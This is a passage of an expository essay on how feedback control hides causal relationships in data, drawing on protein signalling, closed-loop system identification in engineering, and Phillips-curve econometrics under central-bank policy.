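Blom and Mooij then apply these ideas to a chain of proteins that carries signals inside cells. A stimulus activates RAS, which activates RAF, which activates MEK, which activates ERK. In their model, ERK also inhibits the activation of RAS, forming a feedback loop.

When the enzymes that activate and deactivate ERK are saturated, their speeds no longer depend on how much ERK there is:

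rate of change of active ERK = k × MEK − constant

ERK therefore accumulates the error in MEK, and at equilibrium MEK must equal the constant divided by k. That fixes the level of RAF needed to maintain MEK, which fixes the level of RAS. ERK then takes whatever value keeps RAS at that level under the present stimulus. The equilibrium order is MEK → RAF → RAS → ERK, so the arrows linking RAS, RAF and MEK are the reverse of those in the signalling chain.

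Blom and Mooij ran the model to equilibrium 500 times with randomly varying parameters.

| Pair | Link in the signalling chain | Correlation at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus and RAS | Direct | 0.03 |
| Stimulus and RAF | Through RAS | 0.02 |
| Stimulus and MEK | Through RAS and RAF | 0.02 |
| Stimulus and ERK | Through RAS, RAF and MEK | 0.78 |
| RAF and MEK | Direct | 0.98 |
| MEK and ERK | Direct | −0.52 |

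The stimulus is uncorrelated with the first three proteins it reaches but strongly correlated with the last. MEK activates ERK, yet the two are negatively correlated, because ERK inhibits RAS, and a higher resting level of MEK requires more RAS and therefore less ERK.

They next simulated a drug that makes MEK less effective at activating ERK, and ran a simple algorithm called Local Causal Discovery on the results. The algorithm looks for a variable C, here the strength of the drug's effect, that nothing else in the data can have caused. If C and X are dependent, X and Y are dependent, and C and Y are independent given X, it infers that X causes Y. At equilibrium, the drug's strength and RAF are independent given MEK, so the algorithm inferred that MEK causes RAF, but it didn't find the arrow from RAF to MEK.

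The reversed arrow has some basis in this model. A drug that changes how strongly MEK activates ERK has a lasting effect on RAF, while one that changes how strongly RAF activates MEK has no lasting effect on MEK. But if you held RAF at a level you chose, MEK would follow it, which someone who trusted the reversed arrow wouldn't expect.

Blom and Mooij also compared their model with measurements of proteins in individual immune cells, which Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005 and researchers often use to test discovery algorithms. Their model agrees with four of the five observations they considered, while the simple chain RAF → MEK → ERK agrees with two. The simple chain can't explain why a drug that inhibits MEK's activity increased the amounts of active RAF and MEK.

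Any negative feedback from ERK to an earlier protein would tend to produce this result, though, even without perfect adaptation, because inhibiting MEK lowers ERK and so weakens the feedback. And when the cells had also received another stimulant, ICAM-2, the drug left RAF unchanged and raised MEK only slightly.

In the real cells, MEK and ERK show no detectable dependence, although MEK is supposed to activate ERK directly. This is the observation most relevant to faithfulness, and both models get it wrong. The simple chain predicts a positive relationship and the adaptive model a negative one. Blom and Mooij suggest that the researchers may have measured the cells too long after stimulating them, and note that other experiments have found strong correlations between the two proteins.

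The reversed pattern also didn't appear in the real data by the algorithm's criteria. Once MEK was known, RAF still depended on the drug (p ≈ 0.00000003). That dependence was much weaker than the one between MEK and the drug once RAF was known, as we would expect if adaptation were imperfect. But Blom and Mooij caution against drawing conclusions from this. They don't claim their model is realistic, and they note that a model with so many parameters can fit many different patterns in data. The study shows that perfect adaptation can reverse arrows, but it doesn't show that this happened in these cells.

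### Near independence from robust mechanisms

Supporters of faithfulness are probably right that exact independence is rare in organisms. Methylation sites run out, growth dilutes proteins, and calcium falls when a cow starts giving milk. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation "may be extremely rare" and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a cell.

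In chemotaxis, cancellation doesn't require a coincidence, so the usual reason for expecting dependence fails. Near independence persists through a 14-fold change in a key enzyme, and it can mislead researchers almost as badly as exact independence. Suppose a stimulus initially accounts for half the variance in a measurement, and adaptation then removes 95% of its effect. The correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.05, and researchers would need about 1,600 independent observations for a correlation that small to be two standard errors from zero.

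Kennaway is therefore right that good control hides causes without fine tuning, and his explanation fits bacteria better than Andersen's balanced parameters. His exact zeros are less realistic, because biological integrators leak. There are also fewer biological examples than it might seem, since some gene removals appear to have no effect because the conditions that would reveal one weren't tested, or because the organism compensates without controlling any variable.

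Weinberger's emphasis on time scales fits the measurements best. Attractant affects tumbling for several minutes, and this temporary effect steers the bacterium. A biologist who can change a stimulus and take readings before the system adapts will usually see the effect. With only equilibrium data, as in the protein study, a biologist may infer causal arrows that point the wrong way for predicting the next experiment.

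## Control engineering: what can be learned while the controller is running?

Engineers also need to find effects that a controller hides. They call the system being controlled the plant, and they usually have to study it with the controller on. Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) gives three reasons: some plants are unstable without control, some have feedback built in, and most data come from normal operation, when switching off the controller would be expensive. Engineers have therefore worked out when they can recover a plant's behaviour from data recorded with the controller running. They call this closed-loop identification.

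### Measuring the controller upside down

Suppose each unit of output changes the controlled variable by G units, and a proportional controller opposes any change:

P = GO + D

O = r − kP

Here r is an outside signal, meaning anything that moves the output without depending on P or D. For a thermostat, r includes kR, so turning the dial changes it. (Engineering textbooks usually write y, u and v for P, O and D.) Solving the two equations gives

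P = (Gr + D)/(1 + Gk)

O = (r − kD)/(1 + Gk)

An analyst who wants to know G might regress P on O, which means dividing their covariance by the variance of O. If r and D are independent, the slope is

(G var r − k var D)/(var r + k² var D)

With no outside signal, this equals −1/k, so the analyst has measured the inverse of the controller instead of the plant. O is always exactly −kP, so every data point lies on the same line whatever the value of G, and collecting more data doesn't help. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976), a survey published in *Automatica* the following year, credits several earlier papers with pointing this out.

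The table shows the slope for G = 2 and k = 5, along with an estimate that uses r as an instrument, explained below.

| Variance of r divided by variance of D | Slope from regressing P on O | Estimate using r as an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | None |
| 1 | −0.12 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.56 | 2 |

When r varies as much as the disturbance, the regression still gives the wrong sign. When the variance of r is 2.5 times that of the disturbance, the output and the controlled variable are uncorrelated, so a causal discovery algorithm would delete the arrow between them. Unlike the zero correlation in Kennaway's integral controller, this one requires an exact ratio. Even when the variance of r is a hundred times that of the disturbance, the estimated slope is 22% too low.

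The same formula applies at each frequency separately, so splitting the data into slow and fast fluctuations doesn't solve the problem. In Linköping University's exercise, students do this with 10,000 measurements from a simulated loop. The estimated response has a peak that the real plant lacks, and the narrow margin of error around it could easily mislead someone who didn't know the plant's true response.

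Ordinary regression works in Shalizi's *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* because the householder responds only to the outdoor temperature, which the regression includes. But a feedback controller's output is also correlated with disturbances that are missing from the regression because they were not recorded.

### Using an outside signal as an instrument

An instrument is a variable that affects the suspected cause and has no other connection to the effect. In this loop, raising r by one unit raises the output by 1/(1 + Gk) and the controlled variable by G/(1 + Gk). With G = 2 and k = 5, these are 1/11 and 2/11. Dividing the second by the first gives exactly 2:

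cov(P, r)/cov(O, r) = G

The controller shrinks both responses by the same factor, so the factor cancels out in their ratio. Desai and colleagues likewise find that an instrument can recover an effect even when ordinary regression gives it the wrong sign. Economists use unexpected policy changes in the same way.

We can try this on Kennaway's simulation of an integral controller with a randomly moving reference. The true effect of the output O on the controlled variable P is 1. Using the correlations he reports, we get an estimate of about 0.5 by regressing P on O, and about 0.97 by using the reference as an instrument. The difference between 0.97 and 1 is no larger than we would expect by chance in a run of that length.

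Kennaway is still right that methods based on faithfulness don't apply to this loop. The reference works as an instrument because the analyst already knows that it is independent of the disturbance and affects P only through O. A discovery algorithm would have to learn both facts from the data.

An instrument is useful only if it moves the output enough. With n independent observations, the standard error of the estimate is roughly (1 + Gk)σ_D/(σ_r√n). If r varies as much as D, 10,000 observations give a standard error of 0.11 in the example. If r has a tenth of D's standard deviation, the standard error is 1.1, and reducing it to 0.11 would take a million observations.

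An analyst who has no record of the output can use the indirect method, which measures how r affects P and then corrects for the controller. In the example, P rises by s = 2/11 for each unit of r, and G = s/(1 − ks) = 2. This requires knowing the controller very precisely. Someone who thought k was 5.2 instead of 5 would estimate G as 3.3.

Someone who knows nothing about the controller and records only the dial and the temperature can't find G, because different values of G can produce the same response. Turning the dial up by one degree raises the temperature by Gk/(1 + Gk) degrees, which is 10/11 of a degree whether G = 2 and k = 5 or G = 1 and k = 10. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) makes a similar point about a plant whose parameters are easy to identify without feedback.

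### Identifying a loop without an outside signal

When nobody has moved the set point or added anything to the output, whether the plant is identifiable depends on its timing and on what the investigator already knows.

Suppose a room keeps 90% of any excess warmth from one hour to the next, and each unit of heating adds 0.5 degrees by the next hour. Measure P and O as differences from their usual levels, and let the thermostat set O(t) = −P(t). Then

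P(t + 1) = 0.9P(t) + 0.5O(t) + noise = 0.4P(t) + noise

A draughtier room that keeps only 40% of its warmth and has a heater that does nothing would produce exactly the same record. Gustavsson and colleagues use a similar example to show that knowing the controller's gain doesn't help.

Switching between two controllers does help. If the thermostat's gain is 0.5 for part of the time, the room keeps 65% of its excess warmth during that period instead of 40%. Only a heater with an effect of 0.5 fits both figures. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that two suitably different controllers are enough for a linear plant with one input and one controlled variable. Adding a sufficiently varied outside signal also works with any linear feedback.

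A delay can be enough too. If the thermostat responds an hour late, so that O(t) = −P(t − 1), the record follows

P(t + 1) = 0.9P(t) − 0.5P(t − 1) + noise

The room's own memory now produces the first term and the heater produces the second, so an investigator can separate them. But this assumes that the room's temperature depends directly only on the previous hour. If it could also depend on the hour before that, the data would fit a useless heater just as well. They would also fit a useless heater if the weather happened to fluctuate in this pattern. Gustavsson and colleagues show that an investigator can't determine from the same data how much memory the plant has, so the investigator must know this beforehand.

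Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) give a more general condition for linear plants in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*. No outside signal is needed if the controller has enough memory, or the loop has enough delay, relative to the complexity of the plant and the disturbance. Otherwise, a sufficiently varied signal guarantees informative data. The signal must vary because a constant one reveals only where the plant settles, not how it gets there.

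The usual way to exploit timing is the direct method, which predicts the next value of P from earlier values of P and O and ignores the controller. If the prediction is good, the remaining error is the unpredictable part of the disturbance. The earlier output can't have responded to that part, so the method avoids the bias in the simple regression.

This works only if the model describes the disturbance correctly as well as the plant. In the Linköping exercise, a model with the right form for the plant but none for the disturbance gave a very inaccurate result, while one that included both was very close to the truth. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, compares the requirements of the main methods:

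| Method | What someone must record | What the investigator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | O and P | A form of model that fits both the plant and the disturbance |
| Indirect | r and P | The controller's exact rule |
| Instrument | r, O and P | That r is independent of D and affects P only through O |

The direct method is usually the most accurate if its model is right, but it still needs an outside signal, a change of controller or enough delay. The other two methods can work even with a poor model of the disturbance. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) puts these methods in a common framework and compares how they behave with long records.

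### Does feedback make experiments less accurate?

Switching off the controller does not always let an investigator learn more. In the example with G = 2 and k = 5, a given outside signal moves the output 11 times as much when the controller is off, but it also moves the controlled variable 11 times as much, which may be unsafe or ruin the product.

The comparison is fairer if the experiment moves P by the same amount with and without feedback. If varying r adds variation with standard deviation σ_m to P, the standard error of the instrument's estimate is Gσ_D/(σ_m√n). This formula doesn't include the controller's gain, so feedback doesn't change the accuracy. The controller also cuts the effect of other disturbances on P by a factor of 11, so the experiment can move P further before P's total variation reaches a given limit.

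Gustavsson and colleagues also concluded that feedback doesn't necessarily reduce the accuracy of the direct method, and that the best experiment may require feedback. In one example, they fixed the variance of P and looked for the most informative experiment. The best options were to add a random signal to a feedback controller or to switch between two controllers, and except in a special case, no experiment without feedback did as well. In a related example, where they limited the variance of the output instead, an experiment without feedback could be equally good. Their rule of thumb is to control the plant as tightly as possible, then add a random signal until P varies as much as is acceptable.

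Hu and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm. At each step, the algorithm uses its current estimate of the plant to choose an informative signal while keeping the predicted disturbance to P within limits set by the user.

Most of the guarantees are for linear plants. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) presents a method for nonlinear plants with a known controller, but its proof that the estimates converge to the truth covers only linear plants. In its robot experiment, a stronger outside signal pushed the robot further off its intended path. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) also adds an outside signal to the feedback.

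### Bode's integral and where to probe

A controller can't usually suppress disturbances at every frequency. The sensitivity function, S, is the factor by which the controller multiplies a disturbance's effect on P at each frequency. For the proportional loop above, it is 1/(1 + Gk) = 1/11 at every frequency. In real loops G and k depend on frequency, because heaters, rooms and sensors take time to respond. Hendrik Bode's work on amplifiers in the 1940s led to the formula

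∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles)

where ω is frequency. The unstable poles describe how fast the plant or controller would run away without feedback. If neither would, the right-hand side is zero. The logarithm is negative where the controller reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so any reduction at some frequencies requires amplification at others. With unstable poles, there must be more amplification than reduction. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the curve down in one place makes it rise in another.

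The formula assumes that the loop is linear, doesn't change over time and is stable with the controller on. It also assumes that the combined response of plant and controller falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. Kennaway's simplest loop doesn't meet this last condition, because its output affects P instantly. Its integral is −πk/2, and it reduces disturbances at every frequency. Most physical loops have enough lags to meet the condition. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (2025) cites related theorems for loops with time delays and for discrete-time systems.

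Consider a room that takes about ten minutes to respond to its heater, with an integral controller:

| | Gain of 0.1 per minute | Gain of 0.4 per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a daily weather cycle that remains | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Greatest amplification | 1.47 times | 2.28 times |
| Length of the most amplified cycle | 54 minutes | 30 minutes |

Raising the gain suppresses the daily cycle more but amplifies fast disturbances more. Daily averages would show a nearly constant temperature, even though the room would fluctuate more over half-hour cycles than it would without the controller.

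The factor S also applies to a signal an investigator adds to the output. At the higher gain, a signal that repeats every 30 minutes changes the total output by 2.28 times the signal's own size. One that follows a daily cycle changes it by only 1.1% of the signal's size, and a permanent change, such as opening the fuel valve a little wider, has no lasting effect. An investigator who can add only a small signal should therefore choose a frequency that the controller amplifies, which is often close to the frequency at which the loop oscillates after a sudden change.

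Watching the loop at that frequency without adding an outside signal isn't enough, because regressing P on O still measures the controller. The amplified nudge also moves P further, so an investigator who is limited by how far P may move gains nothing from the amplification. A half-hour nudge measures the plant's response to half-hour cycles, which in this room is only 43% of its lasting response. To calculate the lasting response, the investigator must know how the room's lag works.

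Slow changes to the set point avoid this problem, because the controller follows them instead of opposing them. If the dial goes up by one degree and stays there, the temperature and the heating settle at new levels, and the ratio of the two changes gives the lasting effect of heating on temperature. Pintelon and Schoukens (2005), in *ML Identification of Closed-Loop Systems in a Specified Frequency Band*, say that an investigator who uses their method on a limited range of frequencies must know the controller or estimate it too.

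### Causal discovery in controlled plants

These results help explain why discovery algorithms do well on some industrial data and badly on other data. In *Constraint- and Score-Based Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery with Kernels*, the algorithms often missed the effect of acid flow on acidity, which the controller was suppressing. Varying the acid flow at frequencies that the controller doesn't suppress should make this effect easier to find. Moving the set point would instead help reveal the controller's own effect on acidity.

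The plants Ziletti simulated had more outside variation. A recipe moved the set point during every batch, and the valve or other device that carried out the controller's commands also moved in ways the controller had not commanded. The controlled variable therefore kept changing, which probably helps explain why control made so little difference to whether the best methods could find that variable's effect on the product.

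Ziletti's benchmark also shows how ordinary record-keeping can remove evidence. Industrial databases normally store averages over fixed intervals, so the algorithms were given averages too, usually over 32 time steps. With this averaging, a linear test couldn't rule out 9% of the variables that weren't direct causes, even after accounting for the true direct causes. With averages over 4 steps, the figure was 2%. Averaging over intervals longer than a plant's response time also blurs the order of cause and effect, which the direct method relies on.

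Mazaheri and colleagues prove that hard interventions can identify causal structure even when effects cancel, under a weaker assumption than faithfulness. But in a controlled plant, fixing the output means disconnecting the controller. Changing the set point is much less disruptive and happens in many plants anyway. *Nonparametric Data Driven Modeling of Linear Systems* (2018) therefore advises engineers to store the reference signal with the rest of their data. Biologists can rarely do this because, as Kennaway points out, an organism's reference is inside it and may be hard to find.

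## Econometrics: policy that works looks as if it does nothing

An engineer who wants to know what a heater does can add a signal to the control loop. Economists who study a central bank rarely have that option, because the bank won't set interest rates at random to help a researcher. It raises them when it expects inflation and cuts them when it expects a slump, so economists have to judge its policy from records in which it was always trying to keep the economy steady.

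### From Kareken and Solow to Friedman's thermostat

John Kareken and Robert Solow described the problem in 1963. Milton Friedman had estimated how long monetary policy takes to work by comparing the peaks and troughs of money growth with those of the business cycle. Kareken and Solow imagined that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, varied the money supply to offset every disturbance and kept the economy perfectly level. Someone using Friedman's method would see money growth rise and fall while economic activity stayed the same, and would conclude that monetary policy has no effect.

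By the early 1970s economists knew about the problem but mostly ignored it. In *Some Implications of Endogenous Stabilization Policy*, Goldfeld and Blinder (1972) wrote that studies would warn that policy might be endogenous, meaning that it responds to the state of the economy, and then treat it as if it came from outside the economy. They knew of no attempt to find out what difficulties this caused.

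A simple example shows how bad they can be. Suppose that each unit of government stimulus adds one unit of output, and that the government offsets a fraction θ of every shock:

stimulus = −θ × shock

output = stimulus + shock = (1 − θ) × shock

Regressing output on stimulus gives a slope of −(1 − θ)/θ. If the government offsets half of each shock (θ = 0.5), the slope is −1, so stimulus appears to reduce output by as much as it really raises it. If the government offsets 90% (θ = 0.9), the slope is −0.11. With perfect policy the slope is zero, so stimulus appears to have no effect.

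Friedman (2003) introduced the thermostat analogy much later, in *The Fed's Thermostat*. He compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room with no thermostat in a very variable climate, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good thermostat, set a little lower each year.

Friedman explained the Fed's task with an equation, money × velocity = prices × output, where velocity is how many times a year the average dollar is spent. Velocity rose during the 1990s, peaked in 1997 at nearly 20% above its trend, then fell back. The Fed held money growth to 3.2% a year during the rise and let it reach 7.5% a year during the fall, and inflation stayed low throughout.

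Money growth more than doubled between those two periods while inflation hardly moved, so anyone who compared them might think that money growth has no effect on prices. Friedman didn't make this point or discuss correlations in the article. He wanted to explain why the Fed had improved, and his answer was that central banks had adopted a better economic theory. He gave the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, only part of the credit, because central banks in several other countries had improved at about the same time.

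The Canadian economist Nick Rowe drew the inference about correlations in blog posts that called it "Milton Friedman's thermostat". Rowe also added the oil furnace and two econometricians who study it. One concludes that burning oil makes the weather colder, and the other concludes that warm weather reduces the burning of oil, but they agree to switch off the furnace.

In a later post, quoted in Washington Monthly, Rowe gives the example of a driver on a hilly road. A driver who underestimates hills will press the pedal on the way up, but not far enough, so the car slows down as the pedal goes down. This is the same reversal as in the stimulus example. The political scientist Henry Farrell, introducing the quotation, applies it to election campaigns. A campaign may try a certain tactic only when it is already losing, so the tactic is correlated with defeat even if nothing else would have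 worked better.

### The Phillips curve under good policy

The Phillips curve is the tendency of inflation to rise when demand is high. One measure of demand is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain. Another is unemployment, which falls when demand rises. Central banks rely on the Phillips curve when they raise interest rates to reduce inflation, but in many countries the curve has become hard to find in the data.

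McLeay and Tenreyro (2020), in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, explain how it could disappear from the data while still holding. In the simplest version of their argument, inflation (measured from its target) depends on the output gap and on cost shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil:

inflation = s × gap + cost shock

The central bank uses interest rates to choose the gap, and it wants to keep both inflation and the gap small. It therefore minimises

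inflation² + w × gap²

where w is how much it cares about the gap. Substituting the first equation into the second and setting the derivative with respect to the gap to zero gives

s × inflation + w × gap = 0

inflation = −(w/s) × gap

With s = 0.3 and w = 0.25, the observed slope is −0.83, although the true slope is +0.3. When a cost shock would add one point to inflation, the bank reduces output by 0.88%, and inflation rises by only 0.74 points. If the bank cares only about inflation (w = 0), it reduces output by 3.3%. Inflation then never changes, and a plot of inflation against the output gap is a horizontal line.

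Demand shocks don't appear in the result because the bank offsets them completely. A fall in spending lowers both output and inflation, so offsetting it serves both of the bank's aims. A cost shock makes the bank choose between those aims, and the data reflect its choices. As with the proportional controller in a closed loop, the regression measures the policymaker's behaviour instead of the economy. Doubling the true slope to 0.6 would halve the observed slope to −0.42.

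This model predicts a perfect negative relationship, whereas the puzzle in real data is that inflation seems unrelated to the gap. Imperfect policy can explain the difference. Suppose the bank fails to offset some changes in demand, and that these misses are independent of cost shocks. Every miss moves the economy along the true Phillips curve, which pulls the observed slope back towards +0.3:

| Variance of the misses divided by variance of cost shocks | Observed slope |
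|---|---|
| 0 | −0.83 |
| 1 | −0.20 |
| 2.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.29 |

If w is above zero, an exactly flat line would be a coincidence, because nothing forces the ratio to be 2.2. But the observed slope is well below the true slope over a wide range, and a researcher with a few decades of noisy data could easily fail to distinguish it from zero.

### Is this just ordinary endogeneity?

An econometrician could rightly object that this diagnosis is not new. Textbooks have long taught that a regression gives biased answers when the supposed cause responds to the effect or to something else that influences the effect, and Goldfeld and Blinder's joke shows that economists already understood the problem half a century ago. Textbooks also teach remedies, and the dispute is over how well they work when policy is good.

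Rowe argues that controlling for whatever the policymaker was responding to doesn't solve the problem. For the driver, that would mean regressing speed on both the pedal and the slope of the road. If the driver matches the pedal exactly to the hill, the two move together and no regression can separate their effects. He adds that a less skilful driver doesn't help either, because the remaining variation in speed comes from the driver's forecast errors, such as unexpected gusts of wind, which carry no information about the pedal's effect.

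*Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* reaches the opposite conclusion, that ordinary regression recovers the true effects as long as control is imperfect. The two arguments assume different imperfections. Suppose that speed, measured from its target, is

speed = pedal − hill − headwind + gust

where the driver can see the hill and the headwind but not the gust. The researcher records the speed, the pedal and the hill.

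| What the pedal responds to | Remaining variation in speed | Estimated effect of the pedal, with the hill held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The hill (no headwind) | Gusts | No estimate possible |
| The hill, plus random slips of the foot (no headwind) | Slips and gusts | 1, which is correct |
| The hill and the headwind | Gusts | 0 |

Rowe has the first driver in mind and Shalizi the second. A slip of the foot works like a small experiment because it moves the pedal for a reason unrelated to the road. A forecast error provides no such experiment because it changes the speed without moving the pedal.

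The third driver is probably the most like a central bank, because central banks follow many indicators and also use judgment, which makes it hard to list everything they responded to. This driver responds to a headwind that is missing from the researcher's records, so the pedal and the hill no longer move together exactly. The regression can now be run, but the estimated effect of each is zero. If the driver's foot also slips, the estimated effect of the pedal is the variance of the slips divided by the combined variance of the slips and the headwind. When the standard deviation of the headwind is ten times that of the slips, the estimate is about 0.01 instead of 1.

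Rowe is therefore right that controlling for what the policymaker saw doesn't generally solve the problem, but he goes too far in dismissing every kind of imperfection.

Jason Smith instead complains in *Let's not assume that* (Information Transfer Economics, 2018) that if successful policy leaves no evidence of its success, nobody can refute the claim that policy works. He thinks it would be more useful to assume that policy has no effect and test that against the data. He also asks how policymakers could have first learned that policy has any effect.

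A feedback controller doesn't need an accurate model of what it controls. A simple one mainly has to push in the right direction, and not so hard that it makes the system unstable. Economists also have data from before the Fed controlled inflation well, including the earlier decades in Friedman's chart.

The charge that the theory can't be refuted is more serious, but it applies only to data from a period of steady, successful control. One commenter on Smith's post mentions the year-2000 computer bug. Programmers repaired the vulnerable systems, nothing much went wrong, and many people decided that the warnings had been a hoax. To test those warnings, you would look for vulnerable computers that nobody had repaired. The equivalent test for monetary policy is to look for changes in demand that the central bank couldn't offset.

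### One interest rate for fifty states

The Fed sets one interest rate for the whole country. If Texas has a boom while Illinois has a slump, the Fed can't raise rates in one and cut them in the other. Differences between states should therefore reveal the Phillips curve even if national policy is perfect.

Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*. They built price indexes for US states from the government's underlying price records for 1978 to 2018. They concentrated on goods and services that people buy locally, such as restaurant meals, because a company that charges the same price everywhere won't adjust it in response to unemployment in one state.

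They then compared each state's inflation over a year with its unemployment at the start of that year. Subtracting each state's average removes permanent differences between states. Subtracting the average of all states in each quarter removes whatever affected the whole country equally, including national interest rates, national cost shocks and changes in long-run inflation expectations.

| What the comparison removes | Change in inflation for one extra point of unemployment |
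|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.10 |
| Permanent differences between states | −0.02 |
| Permanent differences and national movements | −0.11 |
| The same, using only unemployment changes predicted by demand from elsewhere | −0.34 |

In the raw data, higher unemployment goes with higher inflation, the opposite of what the Phillips curve predicts. The predicted relationship appears once national movements are removed from the data.

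The last row uses an instrument based on changes in demand that have little to do with local costs. When the oil price rises, for example, Texans earn more and spend more in restaurants, for reasons largely unrelated to the cost of running a restaurant there. The estimate is larger mainly because these changes in demand last longer, and firms raise prices more when they expect high demand to continue. Hazell and colleagues therefore also estimated a slope that takes expected future unemployment into account, and got 0.0062 by both methods, with standard errors of 0.0028 and 0.0025. The agreement suggests that local cost shocks aren't distorting the result much.

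Rents respond to unemployment about four times as strongly as other local prices do. With rents included and the estimates converted to national figures, each extra percentage point of unemployment lowers annual inflation by about 0.34 points. A recession that adds five points to unemployment would therefore reduce inflation by about 1.7 points. The effect is real but small, and given the standard errors, it could be nearly twice as large or close to zero.

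### Interest-rate surprises

The state data show how unemployment affects inflation, but not whether the Fed can affect either. To study that, economists look for interest-rate changes that were not responses to the economy, the equivalent of slips of the foot. Christopher Sims developed a statistical method for measuring what happens after unexpected rate rises rather than after all of them. Christina and David Romer later used the Fed's own internal forecasts to remove the part of each rate change that responded to the expected state of the economy. They found the remaining changes had large effects on output and prices.

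Good policy makes interest-rate surprises rare. In *Causation Does not Imply Variation*, Cochrane (2025) says that markets anticipate most rate changes very well, so there are few true shocks to study. The shocks that economists have identified explain almost none of the variation in prices, output and employment. Estimates of their effects have huge standard errors and change a lot with small changes in method. Lasting and temporary rate rises should have different effects, and separating them leaves even fewer cases of each.

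If surprises account for 2% of the variance of inflation, the correlation between surprises and inflation is about 0.14. It takes about 200 independent observations for a correlation of that size to be two standard errors from zero. That is 50 years of quarterly data, and neighbouring quarters aren't independent.

The 2% doesn't show that monetary policy is weak, because it measures only the Fed's departures from its usual response to the economy, not the full effect of interest rates. Cochrane warns more generally against confusing the effect of a cause with the share of variation it explains. In his examples, such as minimum wages and employment, the share is small because other causes vary much more. But interest rates can vary a great deal and still explain little of the variation in inflation, because most of their movements offset other influences on it.

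### When control fails

A central bank can also lose control. Rowe describes a hill so steep that the car slows down even with the pedal on the floor. Club Troppo's *Economic analogies furiously sleep in the collective unconscious* (2012) quotes his explanation that this stands for the point at which a central bank has cut interest rates to zero and can't easily cut them further. Rowe argues that the slowing car confirms the pedal works, because it shows that the driver wants to press harder and can't.

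That isn't quite enough, because a driver who wrongly believed that a useless pedal worked would also press it to the floor. Better evidence would be that the speed stayed steady on smaller hills and began to vary only when the pedal reached its limit. If the pedal were useless, nothing should change at that point.

US interest rates stayed near zero for seven years after 2008, which provided a natural test of the thermostat explanation. If continual adjustments of the interest rate had been all that kept inflation steady, inflation should have become less stable without them. Cochrane describes the period as quiet and points out that prices did not spiral downwards, which fits the thermostat explanation poorly. However, the Fed bought bonds on a large scale during these years, so it hadn't stopped responding altogether.

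Control of inflation slipped more obviously after the pandemic. US consumer price inflation rose from 1.4% in January 2021 to 9.1% in June 2022. The Fed kept interest rates near zero until March 2022 and then raised them above 5% by the middle of 2023, when inflation had fallen to about 3%. Unemployment stayed below 4% from early 2022 until the end of 2023.

Inflation thus fell by six points with almost no rise in unemployment. If each point of unemployment lowers inflation by 0.34 points, unemployment would have had to rise by about 18 points to produce that fall, so something else must have caused most of it. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the initial surge to energy and food prices and to shortages of particular goods, which later eased. Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson argued instead that the Phillips curve is much steeper when vacancies outnumber unemployed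 workers, as they did by nearly two to one in early 2022. In that case, fewer vacancies could reduce inflation without many people losing their jobs.

The episode is hard to interpret because the Fed didn't lose control at random. An engineer can choose when to disconnect a controller, but a central bank tends to lose control when disturbances are unusually large. So the years when policy stopped hiding the Phillips curve also had the largest cost shocks, which distort the curve in another way.

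### A small slope, anchored expectations or good policy?

For two decades before the pandemic, US inflation hardly moved with unemployment. In a calculation by James Stock and Mark Watson that Hazell and colleagues reproduce, an extra point of unemployment went with a 0.67-point fall in the inflation rate from one year to the next between 1960 and 1983, but only a 0.03-point fall between 2000 and early 2019. In McLeay and Tenreyro's theory, good policy produces such a flat relationship. Alternatively, the true effect of unemployment on inflation may be small, or expectations may have become anchored, meaning that people came to expect low inflation in the long run whatever happened to unemployment.

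The state data help to separate these explanations. Here are the falls in inflation for each extra point of unemployment, before and after 1990:

| | 1978–1990 | 1991–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| National movements included | 0.449 | 0.009 |
| National movements removed | 0.198 | 0.090 |

The Phillips curve seems to flatten by a factor of 50 when national movements are included, but only by a factor of about two, which is not statistically significant, when they are removed. Most of the apparent change must therefore have come from something that affected all states together.

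Hazell and colleagues make a good case that the Phillips curve looked steeper than it was in the earlier period because long-run inflation expectations fell while unemployment was high. In the early 1980s the Fed, under Paul Volcker, raised interest rates sharply to end high inflation. Unemployment rose by about five points, which they estimate lowered inflation by only about two points. Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, fell from 10% to 4% between 1981 and 1986. Long-run expectations fell by four points over the same years, which accounts for about two-thirds of the drop.

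In the later period, including national movements makes the slope look ten times flatter instead of steeper. McLeay and Tenreyro's argument predicts a change in this direction, and it appears after the date when Friedman thought the Fed had acquired its thermostat. But the standard errors are large enough that the difference could be due to chance. Subtracting national averages also removes national cost shocks, which flatten the curve whether or not the central bank is doing its job.

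Good policy can't fully explain the small slope, because the slope is small even across states, where the Fed can't offset local demand. Hazell and colleagues also find that, after subtracting long-run expectations, their small slope accounts for the size of national swings in inflation since 1990, including the small fall after 2008. National data alone could not have settled the size of the slope. Hazell and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Sophocles Mavroeidis and colleagues, in which reasonable choices of data and method gave slopes scattered around zero, with the wrong sign about as often as the right one.

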